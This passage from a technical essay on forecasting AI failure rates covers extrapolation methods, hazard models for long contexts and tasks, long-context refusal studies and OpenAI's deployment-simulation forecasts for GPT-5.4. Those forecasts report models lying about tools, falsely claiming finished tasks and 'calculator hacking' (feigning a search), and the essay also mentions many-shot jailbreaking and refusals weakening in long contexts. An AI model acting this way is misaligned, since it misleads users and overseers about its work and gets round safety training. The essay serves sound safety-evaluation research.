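in which the noise is added to the covariate first. A prompt of 30,000 tokens might then behave like one of 45,000 tokens, for example because it contains unusually many separate instructions, and what really matters is the number of instructions. The risks measured on such prompts would reveal part of the curve beyond 32,000 tokens. Their method, *engression*, exploits this by fitting the whole distribution of responses at each covariate value instead of only its mean or median.

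Shen and Meinshausen prove that if the noise is symmetric, independent of X and never larger than η_max, and if g is strictly monotone and nonlinear, then the distribution of the data determines g up to x_max + η_max, so more noise allows longer extrapolation. The result doesn't require bounded slopes. In a test on air-quality data, they trained the same neural networks with engression and with ordinary regression on the lowest quarter of one pollutant's measurements, then predicted a second pollutant at higher values of the first. Engression stayed accurate for some distance beyond the training data and then drifted moderately, while ordinary regression gave widely scattered predictions.

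For the failure tail, the theorem is nearly useless. When g is increasing, the α-quantile of the response at x is g(x + Q_α(η)), where Q_α(η) is the α-quantile of the noise. The method can recover this only while x + Q_α(η) stays below x_max + η_max, so the α-quantile can be forecast to a distance of η_max − Q_α(η). For the median that distance is η_max, and for the highest quantiles it shrinks to zero. Suppose the noise is uniform and amounts to at most one doubling of context length in either direction:

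| Risk level to be forecast | Longest context with a guarantee |
|---|---|
| Median query | 64,000 tokens |
| One query in 10 | about 36,800 tokens |
| One query in 100 | about 32,400 tokens |
| One query in 1,000,000 | less than one token beyond 32,000 |

For the most dangerous queries at the edge of the observed range, the noise is already close to its maximum. If the noise has no upper limit, the theorem covers every quantile at every distance, but Shen and Meinshausen point out that any real sample contains only a finite range of noise.

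For language models, the noise assumption is doubtful because it requires every difference in risk between prompts of equal length to be equivalent to some difference in length. Two prompts of 30,000 tokens can differ in risk because one asks for a recipe and the other for a poison, and adding text to the first request does not turn it into the second. Shen and Meinshausen examined the case where noise enters after g, using a quadratic curve measured at two covariate values. Engression then converges to the straight line through the two points. If risk curves upward, this line underestimates it beyond the observed range.

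### A straight line after a change of scale

*Progression* (Buriticá and Engelke, 2024) makes no assumption about slopes. It transforms both the covariate and the response so that each follows a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric with an exponential tail on each side. If a share s of the sample exceeds a value, and s is below one half, that value becomes −log(2s). The transformed value depends only on how rare the original is, and each tenfold increase in rarity adds 2.3.

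Extreme value theory suggests that the relation between two variables often becomes simple on this scale once the covariate is large. Writing X* and Y* for the transformed variables, Buriticá and Engelke assume that

median(Y* | X* = x*) ≈ a·x* + b·(x*)^β,

with a between −1 and 1 and β at least 0 but below 1. They require the error of the approximation to vanish as x* grows. The coefficient a measures how strongly extreme values of the two variables go together. If the response is an increasing function of the covariate with no noise, a is 1 and b is 0. To make a forecast, the method converts the target covariate value to the Laplace scale, applies the formula, and converts the result back to the response's own scale. Both conversions use generalized Pareto tails, since the values lie beyond most or all of the data.

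Suppose the developer samples real traffic, in which one prompt in 1,000 is longer than 32,000 tokens, and the fitted tail of the lengths implies that one in 8,000 is longer than 256,000. The target length then becomes −log(2/8,000), or 8.3. With a = 0.8 and b = 0, the median response at that length is 6.6, so a typical query of 256,000 tokens would be about as risky as the riskiest one in 1,500 queries of all lengths. The figure would be one in 660 if a were 0.7 and one in 3,500 if a were 0.9.

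Buriticá and Engelke prove that, under basic conditions, the relative error of the forecast median vanishes as the threshold rises, provided the factor by which the target is rarer than the threshold stays bounded. If the developer's threshold is the length that 5% of prompts exceed, the target is 400 times rarer. The theorem is asymptotic, so it can't be used to determine whether a factor of 400 is too large for a given sample. Under stronger conditions on how quickly both tails approach the generalized Pareto form, the factor can grow as the threshold rises, and for some heavy-tailed distributions there is no restriction on it.

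The theorem also assumes that neither variable has an upper endpoint. If the test generator capped prompts at 32,000 tokens, the length distribution has an endpoint and the theorem doesn't apply. Real traffic is also capped, at the longest input the model accepts, so at best the theorem describes an idealized version of it. The response variable has to be on a scale with no upper limit, such as the elicitation score.

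In the standard model with additive noise, the noise must not have a much heavier tail than the part of the response that the covariate explains. This condition could easily fail for language models if the most dangerous queries are dangerous because of their content rather than their length. The guarantee also applies only to the median query at 256,000 tokens, not to the failure tail at that length.

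### When only the direction matters

Developers often have several covariates, such as the number of tokens in the conversation and the number in retrieved documents. We can describe this pair by its size (here the total number of tokens) and its direction (the ratio of the two counts). A context with 8,000 conversation tokens and 24,000 document tokens has the same direction as one with 64,000 and 192,000.

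*On Regression in Extreme Regions* (Clémençon, Huet and Sabourin, 2024) assumes *regular variation* of the covariates. As the size threshold rises, the sizes of covariate vectors above it approach a Pareto distribution, which is heavy-tailed and has no upper limit. Size also becomes independent of both direction and response, so only direction helps predict the response beyond a high threshold. The method takes the k largest covariate vectors, divides each by its size and fits the response to the resulting directions. To predict the response for a larger vector, it applies this fit to the vector's direction, which lies in a region where data exist.

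The assumption implies that a context of 256,000 tokens is no riskier than one of 32,000 tokens with the same proportions, if 32,000 is already above the threshold. When context length is the only covariate, there is only one direction, so the method predicts the same risk at every length above the threshold. A failure rate that still rises by 0.2 to 0.5 orders of magnitude per doubling at the longest tested contexts would contradict the assumption, at least within the tested range.

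The developer can sometimes repair this by rescaling the response. In one example from *Out-of-Distribution generalization of quantile regression with heavy tailed inputs* (Leroux, Dombry and Sabourin, 2026), the response grows in proportion to the size of the covariates, so dividing it by that size leaves a ratio that depends only on their direction. If failures per token behaved like this ratio, a context eight times as long would produce eight times as many failures on average.

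Clémençon and colleagues forecast the conditional mean of a response with known limits. In June 2026, Leroux and colleagues extended the approach to quantiles and dropped the limits on the response. Their method uses support vector machines, which are flexible but penalize complicated functions, and gives error bounds for finite samples. Leroux and colleagues sometimes call this extreme quantile regression, but "extreme" refers to the covariates, and the quantile level is fixed in advance. The bounds control an average prediction error over all large covariate vectors. They don't cover a quantile level of one in a million, where the k largest vectors in a normal test would contain no relevant observation.

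### Applying the slope bound to a tail model

To forecast the failure tail, a developer can apply the slope bound separately to each parameter of a tail model. In the earlier example with an exponential tail, the scale rises from 1.0 to 1.3 over the observed range. Suppose it rose by 0.05 to 0.15 per doubling of context length. If the slope stays within those limits, the scale at 256,000 tokens is between 1.45 and 1.75. With the threshold and failure level from that example, this gives between 10 and 33 failures per million queries.

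That narrow range depends on the shape being exactly zero. If the shape at 256,000 tokens can be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.1, the range widens to 0.08 to 109 failures per million, a factor of about 1,300. So a developer can apply the slope bound to the failure tail, but has to justify it for the shape as well as the scale.

### Why a mechanism is better evidence than a good fit

Pfister and Bühlmann sort extrapolation assumptions into parametric formulas, general constraints such as monotonicity, and known mechanisms. A parametric formula gives the most precise forecast, but a good fit is weak evidence that the formula is correct. They fitted straight lines to two artificial datasets, one generated by a linear relation and the other by a nonlinear one. The typical error within the observed range was 0.31 for the linear data and 0.30 for the nonlinear data, but only the line fitted to the linear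 data was accurate outside that range.

Their example of a mechanism comes from physics. Someone can measure the gravitational constant in a laboratory and use it to calculate the energy needed to launch a rocket into space, although no laboratory covers those distances. The calculation is reliable because many other observations, including some far outside the laboratory, support the law that connects the two. Their contrasting case is a drug tested on adults and then given to infants. Adult data alone can't show how infants will respond, and nobody understands the drug's mechanism well enough to predict it.

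A mechanism can support a functional form in a way that a good fit cannot, because evidence for the mechanism can come from sources other than the curve the developer wants to extend. Suppose a model fails when it misreads any passage in its context, and it misreads each passage independently with the same small probability r. A context with m passages then fails with probability 1 − (1 − r)^m, which is close to rm when rm is small. If the number of passages grows in proportion to context length, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 at 32,000 tokens becomes about 8 in 10,000 at 256,000. The mechanism therefore predicts a single value within the range of 4 to 32 in 10,000 given by the slope bound.

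The developer can also check other predictions that follow from the same mechanism. Failures should be equally common at every position in the context, and shortening some passages shouldn't change the risk from the others. If these predictions hold, they favor a rate proportional to length over other curves that fit the measured rates equally well. If failures cluster near the end of long contexts, the formula is wrong even if it fits the rates up to 32,000 tokens perfectly.

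A mechanism also helps to separate the effect of prompt length from that of whatever accompanies it. In real traffic, people who send long prompts may have different purposes from people who send short ones. Pfister and Bühlmann distinguish observing a covariate value from setting it, and only setting it reveals the covariate's effect. A trend that comes from the mix of users could disappear when the developer lengthens ordinary prompts, or change when ordinary users start sending long ones.

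Few mechanisms in language models are as well supported as the law of gravity. Extreme value theory partly makes up for this in depth extrapolation, because a limit theorem gives a reason to use the generalized Pareto formula besides its fit to the data. No such theorem describes how the scale or shape of a failure tail must change with context length. An explanation invented after seeing a trend adds little unless it predicts something the trend did not already show.

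## Longer contexts and longer tasks

The simplest mechanism linking length to failure is a constant *hazard*. The hazard is the probability of failing at the next step, given no failure so far, where a step can be a token, a passage to read or an action by an agent. If the hazards at successive steps are h₁, h₂ and so on, the probability of getting through n steps without a failure is

S(n) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₙ).

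If every hazard equals h, the survival probability is (1 − h)ⁿ, which falls exponentially with length, as it does over repeated attempts on a single prompt. Suppose 1% of an agent's runs fail within 50 steps. A 400-step run is eight times as long, so 0.99⁸, or 92.3%, of these runs succeed and 7.7% fail.

If we assume that each query has its own constant hazard, we can also forecast the failure tail. A query with elicitation probability p at the tested length then has probability 1 − (1 − p)^r in a run r times as long. Longer runs don't change which queries are riskiest, so Q(n) becomes 1 − (1 − Q(n))^r. For example, when runs are eight times as long, a Q(1,000,000) of 0.09 rises to 0.53.

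Over the same change, the average failure rate can rise by any factor from 1 to 8, depending on how the risk is spread across queries. Measuring the average rate at two lengths therefore can't confirm a forecast of the tail. The length experiments described below all measured averages.

### Hazards that rise or fall

A language model reads its own earlier output before it produces more. A mistake stays in the context and can lead to further mistakes, which makes the hazard rise. The hazard can also fall, for example if the difficult decisions come early and the rest of the task follows from them. A formula called the stretched exponential covers both cases:

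S(n) = exp[−(n/N₀)^κ]

N₀ sets the length at which most runs fail. The hazard is constant when κ = 1, rises when κ is larger and falls when κ is smaller. All three cases below agree on runs of 50 steps:

| Exponent κ | Hazard | Failures within 50 steps | Failures within 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | falling | 1% | 2.8% |
| 1 | constant | 1% | 7.7% |
| 2 | rising | 1% | 47% |

A developer who assumes a constant hazard will overestimate the risk of long runs if the hazard falls as a run continues, and underestimate it if the hazard rises.

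Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that it often falls. They divide the n tokens of a text into k key tokens, which depend on distant context, and the rest, which nearby words largely determine:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k · (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

Here e_key and e_non are the error rates for the two groups. Arbuzov and colleagues expect e_non to approach zero as context accumulates, and k to grow more slowly than n. The probability of a fully correct text then falls as a power law if k grows like the logarithm of n, falls as a stretched exponential if k grows like the square root of n, and levels off if k stops growing.

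Arbuzov and colleagues rely partly on an earlier measurement that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend on distant context. But if that share stays at 9% for longer texts, the number of key tokens k grows in proportion to the length n, and the chance of a fully correct text again decays exponentially, only more slowly. Suppose each key token has a 1% error rate and the others have none. A text of 1,000 tokens with 90 key tokens is then fully correct 40% of the time. For a text of 10,000 tokens, the chance is 0.01% if the share stays constant, 6% if k grows like the square root of length, and 30% if it grows like the logarithm. Arbuzov and colleagues call their paper a synthesis and acknowledge that the two error rates and k have not yet been measured together on one benchmark.

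The hazard in pooled results can also fall because the most vulnerable tasks fail early, as vulnerable prompts do under repeated attempts, even if no single run gets safer as it continues.

### The accuracy cliff in repetitive tasks

Hou, Zhou and colleagues tested the constant hazard directly in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (November 2025). They gave models tasks that repeat one simple operation N times, so the length could change while the operation stayed the same. The tasks were shifting each letter of a string along the alphabet, adding two N-digit numbers, and multiplying strings of Pauli operators, a rule-based symbol calculation from quantum mechanics. An answer counted as correct only if every position was right. They tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, all without tools.

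Most tests used 100 problems at each length, with ten problems in each prompt. Results from the same prompt tended to agree, so the researchers widened their error bars to allow for this. They obtained 19 curves of accuracy against length, and a constant hazard fitted none of them. Accuracy stayed high for short tasks and then fell faster than an exponential. They described the fall with this law:

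accuracy = exp(−β₀ · N · α^(N−1))

β₀ is the error rate per step in the shortest task, and α is the factor by which that rate grows with each added step. The fitted values of α ranged from 1.003 to 1.10, so one added step makes little difference, but the growth compounds. Hou and colleagues call the resulting drop the accuracy cliff and locate it at the length where accuracy reaches 50%. That length ranged from 7 letters for Gemini 2.5 Flash, on strings from a four-letter alphabet, to 344 digits for Gemini 2.5 Pro on addition. These lengths are tiny compared with the models' context limits, so running out of context can't explain the cliff.

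The data are inconsistent with a constant hazard but don't establish this particular law. Hou and colleagues compared this law with three other two-parameter laws. The stretched exponential did best on 14 curves, their own law on three and a logistic function on two. A quadratic law, exp(−aN − bN²), was never the best but often came close. The lengths at which the four laws placed the cliff were usually within 6% of each other and never more than 15% apart.

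That agreement depends on having measured both sides of the cliff. Take an invented task that follows Hou and colleagues' law exactly, with α = 1.02 and 50% accuracy at 100 steps. A developer tests it only at 20 and 50 steps and finds accuracies of 97.2% and 87.9%. All four laws can pass through those two points:

| Law | Length at which accuracy reaches 50% | Accuracy at 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
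| Logistic | 88 steps | 0.3% |
| Hou and colleagues' law | 100 steps | 0.004% |
| Quadratic | 126 steps | 19% |
| Stretched exponential | 139 steps | 28% |
| Constant hazard, fitted at 50 steps | 269 steps | 60% |

The constant hazard gives 95.0% accuracy at 20 steps, which differs from the measured value. With 100 problems at that length, the difference would be about two failures, too few to rule out a constant hazard. A developer who stopped testing at 50 steps could therefore expect 60% accuracy at 200 steps, when the model would almost never complete the task at that length.

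Hou and colleagues also tested splitting long tasks into parts. If the per-step error rate is constant, splitting shouldn't help, because completing two halves in a row is exactly as likely as completing the whole. But on the Pauli task, splitting the problem in two moved Gemini 2.5 Pro's cliff from about 80 positions to 136, and splitting it in three moved it to 155. Gemini 2.5 Flash benefited less because it often made mistakes when recombining the parts. The result for Pro is evidence that the per-step error rate rises with length, and it shows that deployment software can change the relation between task length and failure.

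Hou and colleagues infer from these results that errors at different positions are correlated. This is plausible, but the results don't establish it, because independent errors would produce the same curves if every step had a higher error rate in longer tasks.

### Forecasts for withheld lengths

An *edge hold-out* tests an extrapolation by fitting a curve to the inner part of the observed range and predicting the withheld outer part. Two studies did this for context length and got very different results.

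In *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025) tested 12 versions of Meta's Llama-2 with 7 or 13 billion parameters and context limits from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. The 65,500 test items covered arithmetic, common-sense reasoning and translation. To lengthen the context, they added up to 511 worked examples of the same task. Their formula predicts the score by multiplying a term for training compute by a term for context length, 1 − exp[−B(n/n₀)^β], where n is the number of tokens and B, n₀ and β are fitted constants. Both terms level off as compute and context grow. A penalty cuts the predicted score sharply when the prompt exceeds the model's context limit.

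They then refitted the formula without any results above 10,000 tokens and predicted the withheld scores, which run from 0 to 1:

| Task | Average error when fitted to all lengths | Average error beyond 10,000 tokens when withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.010 | 0.017 |
| Common-sense reasoning | 0.037 | 0.067 |
| Translation | 0.007 | 0.006 |

These errors are small, but the test conditions made forecasting easier. The first few worked examples helped most and later ones added little, so forecasting mainly meant continuing a curve that was already levelling off. The formula also included a penalty for exceeding the context limit from the start. Without that penalty, the average error on arithmetic prompts beyond the limit rose from 0.014 to 0.104.

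An error of 0.006 is also large compared with the rate of a rare failure, since it is 60 times a rate of 1 in 10,000. Montgomery and colleagues warn that their assumptions may not hold under many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that fills a long prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests. Adding more of these examples makes the model less safe.

In September 2026, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, used text that gave the model no help. They scattered up to 20 short records through a collection of essays and asked models to count them. For models that reason step by step before answering, they described accuracy as

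(1 − a)(1 − γ_L)^N,

where N is the number of records, γ_L the probability of an error on each record in a text of length L, and a the probability of a failure unrelated to the count. At any one text length, this is a constant hazard per record. When the researchers withheld one count at a time, the formula predicted the median accuracy of 12 models with a typical error of 3.6 percentage points.

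They then compared five formulas for how γ_L depends on text length, using those medians at lengths from 1,000 to 20,000 tokens. Three formulas predicted the value at a withheld length with typical errors of 4.9 to 5.0 points, while the two based on the logarithm of length had errors of 9.0 points. One of the three best formulas makes the error probability proportional to length plus a constant, and the other two behave similarly while errors are rare. These results favor length over log length for this task, but don't show which of the three best formulas is most accurate.

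The edge hold-out was much harder. After fitting the formulas to texts of up to 20,000 tokens, the researchers predicted accuracy at 25,000 to 100,000 tokens for two models, using 30 passages for each combination of count and length:

| Model | Best formula, withholding one length at a time up to 100,000 tokens | Best formula, withholding all lengths above 20,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 15.5 points | 44.0 points |
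| Gemma-4-31B | 7.0 points | 18.4 points |

The three best formulas gave almost identical errors in the edge hold-out, and the two logarithmic ones did worse. For Qwen3-32B, all five did worse than predicting the average of the withheld results, so agreement between rival curves didn't mean that their forecasts were accurate.

Results on the short texts gave little indication of the later decline in accuracy. Qwen3-32B averaged 98.0% accuracy up to 20,000 tokens but only 72.7% over the whole range, which implies about 50% on the longer texts. Its original context limit was 32,768 tokens, and the researchers had switched off a technique for extending that limit. The forecast thus extended past the limit, although it was fitted only to texts shorter than that.

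On texts of 100,000 tokens with only one record to count, Qwen3-32B answered correctly in 14 of 30 cases. In 12 of the other 16, it reached its limit of 4,096 output tokens, mostly by repeating phrases. Shan and colleagues counted these outputs as errors, so their fitted γ_L reflects both failures to find a record and outputs that reached the token limit.

Performance didn't always decline steadily either. When Gemma-4-31B had to count 20 records without step-by-step reasoning, it was right in none of 30 cases at 5,000 tokens, 21 of 30 at 8,000, and none of 30 at 15,000. The researchers couldn't explain this reversal.

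The shape of the decline may also depend on the model, so a curve that fits one model may not fit another. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes an earlier experiment that gave 20 models up to 500 instructions at once. Some models were nearly perfect up to a critical number of instructions and then deteriorated quickly, while others declined linearly or exponentially.

Kutomanov's own experiment shows how to look for the shape of a trend before choosing a formula for it. GPT-4o mini had to replace words in a meaningless text according to a list of rules, which gave 642,430 replacements from 2,958 requests. The analysis estimates success separately for each doubling of text length and of the word's position in the text, and only then fits smooth curves. Kutomanov leaves out any group in which every replacement is correct, because it has no finite estimate on the log-odds scale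 used in the analysis. In a safety test, the groups without failures would often be the short contexts, so a trend fitted this way would rest mainly on the longer ones.

### Refusals in long contexts

Accuracy on harmless tasks is at best an indirect guide to harmful behavior. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (December 2025) measured how context length affects refusals. They used AgentHarm, a public collection of harmful tasks that an agent carries out with simulated tools, along with harmless versions of the tasks. They ran 44 tasks in their easiest form, with a hint and step-by-step instructions, and added up to 200,000 tokens of irrelevant text in the main experiment. Each test used at least three random seeds, giving at least 132 runs across the 44 tasks.

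With random tokens placed after the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% without added text to about 40% at 200,000 tokens. Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate instead fell from about 80% to about 10% at 200,000 tokens according to the paper's abstract, but to about half its original level, or 40%, according to the results section.

Under either figure, the opposite movements are too large to be noise. A rate measured on 44 tasks has a standard error of at most 7.5 points, even if repeated runs of a task add no information.

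A single trend fitted to both models would be misleading. Their average refusal rate was about 42% without added text. If Grok's rate fell by half, the average at 200,000 tokens was 40%, so the shared trend would be almost flat even though each model's rate changed by at least 35 points. With the abstract's figure for Grok, the average falls to 25%, so the shared trend would go down although GPT-4.1-nano's rate went up. Neither trend would help a developer predict a third model's refusal rate.

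Of the other two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less often up to 50,000 tokens, then much more often near its limit of 128,000. GPT-5 refused most tasks at every length tested, up to 150,000 tokens.

Fitting a separate trend to each model might not work either. GPT-4.1-nano refused more often as the context grew to 200,000 tokens, but less often at 800,000 than at 200,000. A developer who extrapolated from the earlier rise would have wrongly predicted more refusals at 800,000.

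A harmful task succeeds only if the model accepts it and can complete it, so the refusal rate alone does not determine how often such tasks succeed. Grok 4 Fast refused less often in long contexts, but its score on harmless tasks fell to zero at 200,000 tokens, so it had also lost the ability to complete tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmful tasks fell to a third of its original value, while its score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%. DeepSeek-V3.1, by contrast, completed more of the harmful tasks as the context grew to 50,000 tokens.

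Developers should therefore forecast refusals and ability separately. A later model could lose its refusals in long contexts, as Grok 4 Fast did, yet remain as capable as DeepSeek-V3.1. Such a model would be more dangerous than either, and developers could not predict this from the trend in completed harm among earlier models.

Performance depends on the type and position of the added text as well as its length. GPT-4.1-nano did best on harmful tasks when the added text was fiction, followed by related encyclopedia and textbook passages, random tokens and finally descriptions of other tasks. Both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast kept more of their ability when the added text came before the task instead of after it. Real agents mostly fill their context with code and tool output, which Hadeliya and colleagues didn't test. They also caution that the services they used to access the models may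 have applied their own safety filters, and that some refusals may have had causes other than safety training.

Hadeliya and colleagues show that average refusal rates can rise or fall as the context grows, but their experiment does not measure the failure tail. Three runs per task are too few to distinguish an elicitation probability of 0.01 from one of 0.1, and 44 tasks are too few to contain a rare and unusually dangerous query.

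### Task length and the end of the observed range

Task length is a different covariate from context length, since a short prompt can start a long task. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures task length by how long a skilled human needs to do the task. A model's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These horizons are based on average success at ordinary technical work, not on rates of harmful behavior.

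METR fits a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length. With t in minutes, the curve through both horizons is

p(t) = 1 / [1 + (t/289)^0.585].

Setting p to 0.99 gives a task length of about 7 seconds. A constant hazard through the 50% horizon gives 99% success at about 4 minutes, nearly 40 times longer, but puts 80% success at 93 minutes instead of 27. A stretched exponential can match both horizons, with κ = 0.48:

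| Curve | 99% success | 80% success | Success rate at 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic in log length | 7 seconds | 27 minutes | 33% |
| Stretched exponential | 2.5 seconds | 27 minutes | 29% |
| Constant hazard | 4 minutes | 93 minutes | 10% |

METR reads both horizons off the same fitted logistic curve, so that curve's match is not evidence for it. The table does show how much a forecast of high reliability depends on the choice of curve, so someone who needs 99% success should measure it directly on short tasks.

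The two curves that match both horizons have a falling hazard, which a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce even if Claude Opus 4.5 doesn't become more reliable the longer it works. METR's tasks of equal length differ in difficulty, and its long tasks aren't repetitions of its short ones. Hou and colleagues found a rising hazard when they repeated the same operation.

The measured horizon also depends on the tasks and the statistical model. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 320 minutes on a revised set of tasks, compared with 289 minutes on the original set. In March 2026, a correction to the analysis lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

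Newer models have since reached the limit of what METR can reliably measure. In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR also said its June figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust.

If a model still succeeds on most of the longest tasks, its 50% horizon lies beyond them, and estimating it requires extending the curve. Suppose a model succeeds on 70% of 16-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon would be 68 hours with the slope of Claude Opus 4.5's curve, 0.585, but 37 hours with a slope of 1. Only tests on longer tasks could show which estimate is right.

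If the success rate hasn't fallen to the chosen level by the edge of the measured region, Kutomanov's rule is to report the direct estimate only as a lower bound and to label any number read off the fitted curve as an extrapolation. For example, "at least 16 hours" is a lower bound, while 37 or 68 hours would have to be labeled extrapolations.

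## Larger and newer models

A tester can change the length of a prompt without changing the model, but a developer who moves to a model ten times larger usually also changes the training data, the *post-training* that turns the raw model into an assistant, and the filters around it. A failure trend across model sizes therefore combines the effects of all these changes, and it continues only if they all continue in the same direction.

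The effect of size is hard to isolate, even within one open model family. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) points out that Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models differ in depth, width and pretraining settings as well as in parameter count. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, so their total and active parameter counts can differ by a factor of ten or more.

There are also few models to fit. In Canale's review of how risks change with size, most comparisons cover two to five sizes of one model family. A straight line fitted to three models leaves one degree of freedom, so a 95% interval extends 12.7 standard errors on each side, compared with about 2 for a large sample. The standard error also grows as the line extends past the largest model.

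Developers forecast training loss with some success, but a smooth loss curve doesn't imply that behavior changes smoothly. Zhao and Ren attribute some apparently sudden abilities to scoring rules that respond nonlinearly to gradual improvement. Suppose a harmful answer consists of 20 tokens, and each token's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 over three models. The loss per token falls from 0.69 to 0.36 to 0.11, while the probability of the whole answer rises from about one in a million to one in 1,250 to one in 8. Training loss is also an average over all kinds of text, so it can keep falling smoothly whatever happens to the probability of one harmful answer.

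### Replaying old traffic through a new model

Once the new model exists, a developer can test it directly, and the main unknown is what users will ask it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, July 2026) describes how OpenAI tested its GPT-5 series using a method called *deployment simulation*.

One forecasting method draws user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model and deletes everything after each chosen message. The unreleased model then writes the next reply in an imitation of the real product. An automatic auditor searches the replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehavior, and a GPT-5 grader with fixed instructions counts the known kinds. The share of replies in each category is the forecast for the new model. After release, the same graders run on real traffic to check the forecast.

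The study tracked 20 categories. Eleven cover harmful content, such as hate, help with violent crime, and replies that encourage delusions or emotional dependence. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts or falsely claiming to have finished a task. The data came from about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models between August 2025 and March 2026. Williams and colleagues excluded business accounts, the API, the coding agent and any conversation with an attached file, so the forecasts don't cover those uses.

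All the forecasts are of average failure rates. The new model writes only one reply to each conversation, so the method does not estimate the failure tail.

### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

Williams and colleagues preregistered their forecasts for GPT-5.4, filing the predictions and scoring rules before looking at the outcomes. They filed a first version on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. They then improved the simulation and filed new forecasts, the ones that were scored, on April 20, after the release but one day before anyone on the team saw the results. After seeing the results, the team found and fixed two errors in the rival forecasts, and both corrections made those forecasts stronger.

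The outcomes came from about 700,000 conversations in the second and third weeks after release. These are six of the 20 categories, in failures per 100,000 replies:

| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
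| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Williams and colleagues describe their forecasts over three releases as generally within a factor of 2 to 5 of the actual rates. Based on the published rates, 15 of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were within a factor of 2 and 19 were within a factor of 5. The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. That forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

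All five forecasts that missed by more than a factor of 2 were too low, and underestimates are the dangerous kind of error when deciding whether to release a model.

The simulation was also no more accurate than assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail exactly as often as GPT-5.2, although Williams and colleagues had predicted it would be. They scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the observed counts. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The assumption of no change was never wrong by much more than a factor of 5.

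That assumption does well when rates change little, and about half of them hardly changed. The simulation did better in eight of the 11 categories whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. A developer doesn't know in advance which categories will change, but the simulation is useful for predicting direction. Over three releases, it correctly predicted whether a rate would rise or fall in 84% of the cases where the rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5.

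To find the source of the errors, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. Any difference from its real failure rates had to come from the simulation of the product, not from a change in what users asked. Inaccuracies in the simulation accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect a difference in how the simulation generated replies and report that they have since fixed it, but the GPT-5.4 forecasts can't show whether the fix works.

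In a typical category, failure rates varied more within one model's deployment than between one model and the next. OpenAI updated system prompts during these periods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a new model. It does suggest that failure rates depend only partly on which model is deployed.

Simulation is harder when a model acts through tools, because a replayed command may need files or services that have since changed. The team tried to solve this by having another model generate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 sessions of OpenAI's internal coding agent. When a model had to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time with a basic simulator. When the simulator also had the original session, the matching code, past tool responses and read-only network access, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

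Outside researchers can't replay private traffic, so the team also tried 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. This is a modest increase for data about two years old, although WildChat comes from ChatGPT users and may suit other companies' models less well.

### A trend fitted on three earlier models

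Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with a second rival, which extrapolates across models in the usual way. OpenAI regularly tests its models on *Challenging Prompts*, real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. For each of nine content categories, the team fitted

log q = α log x + β,

where x is a model's failure rate on those prompts and q its failure rate in real use. GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 supplied the three points for each line. Entering GPT-5.4's test result for x then gave a forecast of q.

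The simulation was more accurate in six of the nine categories. The test on the average score gave p = 0.047, but Williams and colleagues don't treat that result as confirmation, because they corrected the fitted lines after seeing the outcomes.

Two of the lines gave very inaccurate predictions. On prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, the earlier models had failed between 7.7% and 16.3% of the time, while GPT-5.4 never failed. This put GPT-5.4 outside the observed range, where the line (whose slope is about 0.8 on the published figures) predicted 0.7 failures per 100,000 replies. The actual rate was 11.4, only slightly below GPT-5.2's 13.2 despite the much better test result.

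For extremism, no model had failed any test prompt. The team replaced the zeros with small positive values to make the logarithms finite, so the line was fitted to data that showed no real differences between models. It forecast 0.1 failures per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 4.6.

GPT-5.4's result on self-harm prompts, 1.3%, was also well outside the earlier range of 4.7% to 7.2%, yet the forecast was good (4.5 against 3.7). The three earlier models had almost the same failure rate in real use, so the line was nearly flat and extending it added little error. The forecast's accuracy is therefore evidence that the rate was stable, not that the test result predicts it.

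### What the detection floor leaves unknown

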